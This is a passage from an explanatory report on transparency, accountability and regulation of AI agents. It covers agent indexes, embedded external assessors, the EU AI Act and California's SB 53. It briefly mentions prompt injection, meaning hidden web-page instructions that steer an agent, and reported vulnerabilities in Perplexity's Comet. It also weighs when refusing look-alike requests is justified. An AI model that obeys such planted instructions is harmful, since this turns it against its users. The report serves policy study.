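In a model card, a developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A system card is supposed to cover the product as well, although companies use the two labels loosely. Staufer and colleagues found that only four products have their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts these four against the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, which makes the share look better than four of all 30 agents.

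The count of four may be too high, since elsewhere in the paper Staufer and colleagues count only two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code's entry suggests why the counts differ. For risks, safety results and benchmarks, it refers readers to the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5, because that card has a section on misuse of agents. Claude Code is the best-documented product in the Index, yet much of its safety evidence comes from a document about its model. Users could not have learned from such a document about the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, because all three were in the software around the model.

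Testing the models is still useful, especially because nearly all of the 30 agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The exceptions are mainly agents from Chinese developers that run their own models. Evaluators can concentrate on a few models, and a weakness they find in one is relevant to many products. This shared dependence also means that one bad update or outage can affect many products at once.

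### What users and websites can see

Ten of the 30 agents show users a detailed trace of their actions with visible reasoning, and another six show summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool calls. For many of the enterprise platforms, public documents don't make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs. A company may learn more while negotiating a contract, after it has already narrowed its choice.

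Twenty-three of the 30 products are fully closed. The developers of the other seven, including OpenAI Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, publish the code of the agent framework or harness. Anyone who reads that code can check how the harness builds a context, even if the model is closed. Users of Claude Code could not check this when its harness was deleting old reasoning.

Websites that agents visit have even less information. Only seven agents have published, stable identifiers that a site can check, and six look to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. A site can use a public key to confirm that a signed request came from ChatGPT Agent, which would help the site trace something like the false tip in Philadelphia.

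### Who controls and who can see each part

Staufer and colleagues examine three products in detail. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and the user must approve sensitive steps such as purchases. Perplexity, a search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Once given a task, the agent proceeds without approval steps, and the user can't easily intervene until it finishes. HubSpot, a business software company, makes Breeze. Its customers create an agent by filling in a template, and they decide what the agent may do and whether a person must approve its actions. HubSpot's software automatically selects which OpenAI model the agent uses.

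| Part | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI controls it and can inspect it | Mainly outside suppliers control it; Perplexity sees inputs and outputs | OpenAI controls it; HubSpot sees inputs and outputs |
| Harness | OpenAI controls and sees it | Perplexity controls and sees it | HubSpot controls and sees it |
| Configuration | OpenAI sets it; the user gives the task and approves sensitive steps | Perplexity sets it; the user gives the task | The customer fills in HubSpot's template and sets permissions and triggers |
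| Tools | OpenAI runs the virtual browser and terminal; others run the websites | Perplexity runs the browser; others run the websites | Mostly the customer's internal databases and business tools |
| Setting of use | OpenAI can see much of it | Perplexity has direct access through the browser | The customer controls it; HubSpot may see only part |

The 2025 AI Agent Index gives more detail on who controls each part of a system than on who can see it, so some entries about who can see a part are inferred from who runs it.

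Suppose a company uses HubSpot's Breeze to send renewal offers, and one client receives an offer at half price. An employee had written "be generous to loyal clients" in a template field. HubSpot had reworded the text around that field, and OpenAI had released a new model version that took the combined wording literally. The company sees its own instruction and the offer, and HubSpot sees the full template. OpenAI can inspect the model but doesn't know what the correct price was.

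Write $F$ for the set of parts that together caused the error and $V_i$ for the parts that party $i$ can see. It is then possible that

$$F \subseteq V_1 \cup V_2 \cup V_3 \quad \text{but} \quad F \not\subseteq V_i \text{ for every } i$$

If the three companies kept records, they could find the cause by pooling them. But each has a reason to hesitate, because the records may show that it has to pay for the mistake.

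Staufer and colleagues also say that such divisions can lead to sturdier designs. They suggest that websites and agents with no reason to trust each other may push the industry towards stronger security standards, and they make a similar point about platforms like Breeze. They don't develop the argument, but a company that cannot inspect a model has a good reason to limit what the model can do. Breeze's agents work mostly inside a company's own databases, and their permissions apply whatever the model outputs.

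Perplexity's Comet also depends on parts the company doesn't control, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented containment for it beyond measures against prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions for the agent. Security researchers found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in Comet in 2025. ChatGPT Agent is the best documented of the three, and its developer, OpenAI, controls the most parts. But OpenAI is also a much larger AI developer than the other two companies, so its control over the parts may not explain the better documentation.

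### What a score for the whole company misses

Another index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies that develop foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can build on. It used 100 indicators of what the companies disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025.

The 17-point drop is partly due to changes in the index. The researchers rewrote the indicators, made several of them stricter, and scored four companies for the first time: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. These four average 21.5 points, while the nine companies that had taken part before average about 49. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. But part of the drop does reflect less disclosure.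 In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

Most of the indicators concern training data, computing power, evaluations and company policies. Only a few concern products, such as whether users can see a model's intermediate reasoning. A company can satisfy the indicator on system prompts by publishing the default prompt for a single distribution channel, even if it keeps the prompts for its other products secret. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers o3 and o4-mini, so readers can learn little about ChatGPT Agent or Codex from OpenAI's score. Perplexity and HubSpot have no score.

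The two indexes can give quite different impressions of the same company. IBM scored 95 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest score in that index's three years. Yet the 2025 AI Agent Index lists IBM's watsonx and HubSpot Breeze among four products that act autonomously and have no documented way to stop them. Anthropic is in a middle group that averages 36 points on the transparency index, although its Claude Code has the most complete safety entries of the 30 agents in the Agent Index.

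### Who needs which information

Publishing more documents helps only people who know about them and can use them. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Respondents rated how important 13 kinds of information were, including source citations, system prompts and independent audits, and reported whether each was available in a tool they used.

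| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Average importance of the 13 kinds of information (0 to 100) | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share reporting that they are available | 47% | 65% | 60% |

The three groups consider the information about equally important, but users are much less likely to think it is available. Users may be right about the tools they use, or they may not know where to look. Either way, another system card would probably do little for users, most of whom have never heard of one. The availability figures also leave out people who answered "I don't know", and 121 of the 400 respondents could not say whether independent audits were available.

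The information people want also depends on their task. For an ordinary question, 72% of users included sources among the three features they would find most useful, and only 12% included a statement of what the system should not be used for. For a health question, 44% included that statement. Builders became more interested in matters such as audits and training data when they had to choose between models. A single document for all these uses would be too technical for someone asking a health question and not detailed enough for someone choosing a model.

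The sample is only a rough guide, since the researchers found most of the policymakers through personal contacts. The survey also had no separate group for people who investigate failures. None of its 13 items is a record of a particular run, which someone disputing a refund would need.

### Why developers withhold information

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Smith and colleagues add that companies may also withhold information because of concerns about privacy, intellectual property and copyright lawsuits.

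These are strong reasons to withhold the exact rules of a filter or a full trace of a customer's conversation. It is less clear how an attacker would benefit from knowing whether anyone had tested a product with its tools switched on. Companies also have some choice about what they keep secret for commercial reasons. IBM met six indicators that no other company met, and Wan and colleagues conclude that differences between companies mostly reflect how much each prioritizes transparency. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do.

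### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company can also show confidential information to outsiders who then publish their conclusions. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to a Ukrainian news article, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

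METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it had announced in October. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors make faster progress. METR was free to disclose the removal, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

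On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They may also read selected internal safety tests and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, but it doesn't pay Transluce.

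Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, and that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying models during training, evaluation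 and use, also with limited access. They may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.

The case for placing evaluators inside a company rests partly on the distinction between models and systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can't check, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. An assessor inside OpenAI may be able to check this for OpenAI's own use of its models. For the half-price offer, though, that assessor would still have no access to HubSpot's template or the instruction the employee wrote in it.

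## The EU AI Act: separate duties for models and for systems

METR and the other outside assessors work at Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes some testing and disclosure compulsory. It gives one set of duties to companies that supply models and another to those that supply or use systems. How well this division can work depends partly on whether anyone can judge a model's safety in isolation, which is an older dispute.

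### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can prevent misuse through the model alone. Their main example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. A real colleague might send exactly the same words. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives, so a developer can stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong where the attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

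They think the argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and prompt injection than to misuse, which is the essay's main subject. They also accept that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful whatever anyone does with them. At first they listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. A developer may still choose to block all nude images, because users lose much less than they would if all emails were blocked.

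The lawyer O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that developers can sometimes improve safety by changing the model, and should at other times act on the system or its setting. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor don't dismiss safety training, O'Keefe doesn't claim it is sufficient, and they disagree mostly about how often changing the model is worthwhile.

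The point about nude images suggests a way to decide. Suppose a share $p$ of requests that look alike are malicious. Helping with a malicious request does harm $L$, and refusing a legitimate one loses a benefit $b$. Refusing all of them is better when

$$pL > (1-p)\,b$$

If one request in 10,000 is malicious, the harm has to be about 10,000 times the benefit to justify refusing them all. That is unlikely for ordinary emails but may well be true of detailed help with growing a dangerous pathogen, even if nearly everyone who asks is a legitimate researcher. So a model's inability to tell good requests from bad ones doesn't show that it should answer them all. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the information is already on the internet and the laboratory work is the hard part, which makes $L$ small. But that judgement was about the models of 2024 and needs checking again for each more capable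 model.

Some harms can be recognised from the output, while others depend on facts outside it.

| Possible harm | Can someone judge it from the output alone? |
|---|---|
| AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Yes |
| A wrong answer about how to vote | Largely, by checking the facts |
| An intimate image of a real adult | No, it depends on consent |
| A persuasive email with a link | No, it depends on what the link opens |
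| A low ranking for a job applicant | No, it depends on the job, the other applicants and the law |

Even in the first two rows, a test of the model alone doesn't show how often a product will cause the harm. In the Bloomberg experiment, adding documents made most of the models less safe. The experiment also supports O'Keefe, because harmless documents barely affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Good training can make a model safer in many systems at once, but each system still needs to be tested.

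Engineers faced a similar question long before generative AI. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the testing of general-purpose models, which it calls upstream safety, with traditional safety engineering, which it calls downstream. A downstream engineer starts from a hazard in a particular place and looks for the faults that could cause it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs limits on its force. In a factory, the same robot mostly endangers maintenance staff, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

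Some car-industry standards allow engineers to analyse a part without knowing where it will be used. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, because a car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle, or a combination, and the engineers had to consider every arrangement. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

Their comparison also gives a reason to examine models separately. Safety engineers pay special attention to failures with far-reaching effects, such as an aircraft engine that breaks apart and cuts power, fuel and hydraulic lines together. They also look for single causes that could make several parts fail at once. A weakness in a model used by many products could be such a cause.

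### How the Act separates a model from a system

The Act defines AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up version of the Act). Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many kinds of product (quoted by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, in *General-purpose AI models*).

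*Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, explains where the model ends and the system begins, which neither definition settles alone. A model is an essential component of a system, but it becomes a system only when someone adds further components, "such as for example a user interface". The bare web page from the first section is therefore already a system, as it was for Feuerriegel and colleagues.

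The recital also lists an API as one way to put a model on the market, although some APIs supply a small system rather than the model alone.

If a company trains a large model and offers it only inside its own chatbot, the model still counts as being on the market under recital 97. The company therefore has the duties for models as well as any duties for the chatbot. The recital exempts a model used purely for internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable ones, are always subject to the relevant duties.

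The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's help desk, the AI Act Service Desk, says that an agent will typically contain at least a general-purpose model and will usually count as a system because it has some form of interface. The rules for models and the rules for systems can therefore both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

For models, the Commission relies heavily on the computation used in training. Under the guidelines summarised in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses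 more than a third of the original training computation.

These thresholds leave out most of what this report has described, because a new harness, system prompt or document store uses no training computation. A new harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, but that change does not count as modifying the model under the Commission's test. The Commission can, however, consider autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether to designate a smaller model as having systemic risk.

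### What each party has to do

The strictest duties for systems apply to those the Act classifies as high-risk. These include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, education or law enforcement.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation for the authorities; information for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training content |
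| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The duties above, plus model evaluations, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management; checks on data; technical documentation; automatic logging; instructions for use; a design that people can oversee; accuracy and robustness; monitoring after release; incident reports |
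| Deployer of a high-risk system | Following the instructions; assigning competent people to oversee the system; monitoring it; keeping the logs under its control |

Most systems are in none of these rows. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. That estimate predates ChatGPT, and chatbots now have to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The shop in the first section would have to make sure its refund assistant does this. But the assistant is probably not high-risk, so the Act's logging rules would not require the shop to keep a record of the old policy page or the stored note.

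According to the European Commission, model providers must tell the companies that build on a model what it is for, how to integrate it, what inputs and outputs it handles, and what kind of data it was trained on. The aim is to help these companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations. But the Commission's list doesn't include how the model behaves with retrieved documents, stored memories or particular harnesses. A provider could therefore supply everything on the list without warning a company of an effect like the one An and colleagues found.

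The provider of an open model can be exempt from supplying this documentation if the model poses no systemic risk. A company that builds on such a model may therefore have to work out the model's limitations from published information and its own tests.

### A recruitment assistant

Suppose a software firm builds an assistant that ranks job applicants. It licenses a model from an AI company and adds web search and retrieval from an employer's files. The employer buys the assistant and uses it to choose which 10 of 60 applicants to interview. Analysing job applications is a high-risk use under the Act, so the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is its deployer.

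| | AI company | Software firm | Employer | Search company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | The model | The whole assistant | No technical documentation | Nothing |
| Log | No duty under the high-risk rules | Build in logging and keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls | Nothing |
| Oversee | Nothing in this assistant | Design it so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people to do so | Nothing |
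| Report serious incidents | To the Commission's AI Office, if the model has systemic risk | To the national authority | To the software firm and the authority | Nothing |

The table assumes that the search company doesn't know what its results are used for. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, considers this likely, because the assistant connects to the search service only while it is running. He also thinks a builder is unlikely to get a written agreement from such a service.

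The parties' roles can change. If the employer instead used an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, it would change the chatbot's intended purpose and, under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in the software firm's column. The chatbot's original provider would have to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do that.

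Suppose an accountant with 12 years of experience ends up in 41st place and gets no interview. The assistant had searched for the accountant's name and found a court report about a different person with the same name. The firm's system prompt included an instruction to take "risks to the employer's reputation" seriously. The search company had recently changed how it ranked results, which moved the court report to the top. The AI company had also released a new version of the model, which relied more on search results than the old one did. The recruiter saw the ranking of candidates and a one-line summary.

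The changes may have caused the mistake only in combination. The old model might not have linked the court report to the same person, and the old search ranking might not have returned it. Without the line about reputation, the assistant might have treated the report as irrelevant.

The Act makes the software firm responsible for its assistant, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to test the new model version together with the new search ranking. The firm comes closest to having such a duty, because it must manage the risks of the whole assistant throughout its life and monitor it after release. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse also mentions interaction with other systems. But the duty to manage risks covers only known and foreseeable ones, and the firm could argue that it couldn't foresee a combination of two changes that nobody had told it about. The AI company has to assess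 systemic risks, which normally wouldn't include the ranking of one accountant, and the search company has no duty at all.

The records are divided in the same way. Schnurr points out that a system's provider must keep only the logs under its control, and typically can't see logs at the other end of an API. The software firm could avoid much of this problem by saving the search results and the full context each time, as the earlier section on failure traces suggests. But a general duty to log relevant events doesn't clearly require that much detail.

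A human overseer might not catch the mistake either, since people who approve an agent's actions after reading a short description miss many errors. The firm would have met the duty more usefully if it had shown the recruiter the court report beside the application, with its date and the person's age.

It is also uncertain whether anyone would have to report the incident. The reporting duty covers "serious incidents", which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. A single mix-up of names may not qualify. If such mix-ups mostly affected people from one ethnic group because many of them share a few surnames, they might amount to discrimination, but someone would have to compare many applications to notice the pattern.

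### How information should pass between companies

Article 25(4) is meant to help the software firm with this problem. The firm and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for its assistant must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The Act requires the agreement to enable the firm to comply, but doesn't otherwise specify its terms.

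Schnurr compares two ways of organising this. The firm could make a separate agreement with every supplier in the chain, or it could deal only with its direct suppliers, who would collect information from theirs. Under the second arrangement, a firm that reaches the model through a cloud company would ask the cloud company, which would ask the AI company. Schnurr recommends this arrangement because a firm can't sign an agreement with a supplier it doesn't know about. He would also limit the duties to suppliers that have a direct contract with the firm concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, rules meant for high-risk systems could spread to much of the digital economy.

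These limits are practical, but they exclude the search company. Schnurr separately proposes that the more an input affects a system's risks, the more information the builder should be able to request about it. By that standard, the firm had a strong reason to ask about changes to the search results, yet it would have no right to an answer. (Schnurr's paper appeared in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although he alone is responsible for its conclusions.)

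Schnurr's proposals would help more with the new model version. The supplier would tell the builder about updates, new risks and vulnerabilities without being asked, because the builder may not know there is anything to ask about. The builder would request information specific to its own product, such as logs from the week of an incident. Information too sensitive to share with a customer could go to a regulator or a trusted third party, though he notes that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this.

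The duty to make a written agreement covers general-purpose models even when they are free and open-source, though it exempts other free and open-source tools and components. Anyone can download an open model without contacting its developer, so it is hard to see how the developer could make an individual agreement with every firm that does.

### What the Code of Practice asks of model providers

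Companies whose models have systemic risk can show that they meet their duties by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code goes further than the Act's definitions in treating a model as something that people will put into a system. The AI Act Service Desk points to several passages about autonomy and agents in the Code's safety and security chapter. When looking for sources of risk, signatories must consider a model's access to tools, its level of human oversight, and its interactions with other AI systems.

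The Code also requires signatories to test a model in a harness that matches the conditions in which people are expected to use it, including its tools and scaffolding. Signatories judge those conditions from the products planned for the model and from those they know people have built with similar models. A company that tested Opus 4.5 only in CORE-Agent, when Claude Code was already on sale, would probably not have met this requirement.

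This still leaves out harnesses that nobody has built yet and products the company doesn't know about. The Code is also concerned with systemic risks, four of which every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A signatory might thoroughly test whether its model can break into a network when given a web browser and a good harness, but never test how it treats two accountants with the same name.

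### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, on 27 July, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them. The new dates are in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text:

- 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas, including recruitment
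- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of their role in regulated products

The reasons appear in Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. (The Service Desk's page on agents still gives the old date.)

Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so the requirement for written agreements between builders and suppliers is also delayed. The duties of model providers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. At the end of 2026, the AI company in the example must already document its model, while the software firm has another year before it must log anything under the Act.

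The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly after it, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption suits machines whose design stays the same for years better than generative systems. The software firm might replace the model twice a year and edit the system prompt every week, and the new law doesn't define which of these changes would be significant. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, since one line about brevity measurably worsened Claude Code.

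The Omnibus also strengthened the rules on cooperation. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement to extend these duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The final text of Article 25(4) names AI models, and the amended Article 99 now allows fines for breaching the cooperation duties. The requirements to explain failure modes and provide access for testing are also new.

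Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers any system in which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent them. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, suitable measures could include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, as well as filters, usage restrictions and monitoring for abuse.

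The Act offers one answer to O'Keefe's dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor by making the provider responsible for the system as a whole. The provider may act on the model, the software around it or both. The Act also addresses the problem that a model can't determine who has consented. If a system is intended to produce intimate images, its provider should distribute it in a way that allows consent to be collected and demonstrated reliably.

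### One company or two: who supervises the system

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most systems. The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. According to Digital Policy Alert, this change took effect on 2 August 2026.

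There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions. Recruitment is not among them. The supervisor of a recruitment assistant therefore depends on who built it:

| | Software firm builds it on a licensed model | AI company builds it on its own model |
|---|---|---|
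| Model | AI Office | AI Office |
| Assistant | National authority | AI Office |
| Employer's use of it | National authority | National authority |

In the second column, one authority can examine the model, the harness and the system prompt together. It can order the company to give access to the system, explain it and keep relevant data. It can also inspect offices and question staff. In the first column, the national authority may need the AI Office to request documents about the model on its behalf. When more companies are involved in an error, more authorities may have to cooperate to explain it.

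Even the AI Office would not see everything, because national authorities still supervise the employer's files and the recruiter's decisions unless the employer belongs to the same group as the AI company.

The AI Office is also responsible for AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Grok's bot on X qualifies on both grounds, because X is such a platform and the same group makes the model and the bot. An investigator would no longer have to determine whether the weights or the appended instructions caused the July 2025 posts before knowing which authority to ask.

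### A law that regulates by model

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is narrower. It applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model before or when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

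Regulating by model has the advantage of affecting only a handful of companies, which know that they are covered. They cannot shift their duties onto a customer by pointing to the customer's system prompt. But the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations is the same figure that Narayanan and Kapoor called arbitrary in 2024, and it measures the computation used in training, not what anyone builds around the model afterwards. The software firm in the example would have no duties under SB 53, however much its harness changed the model's behaviour. California regulates automated hiring tools separately, through its employment discrimination rules.
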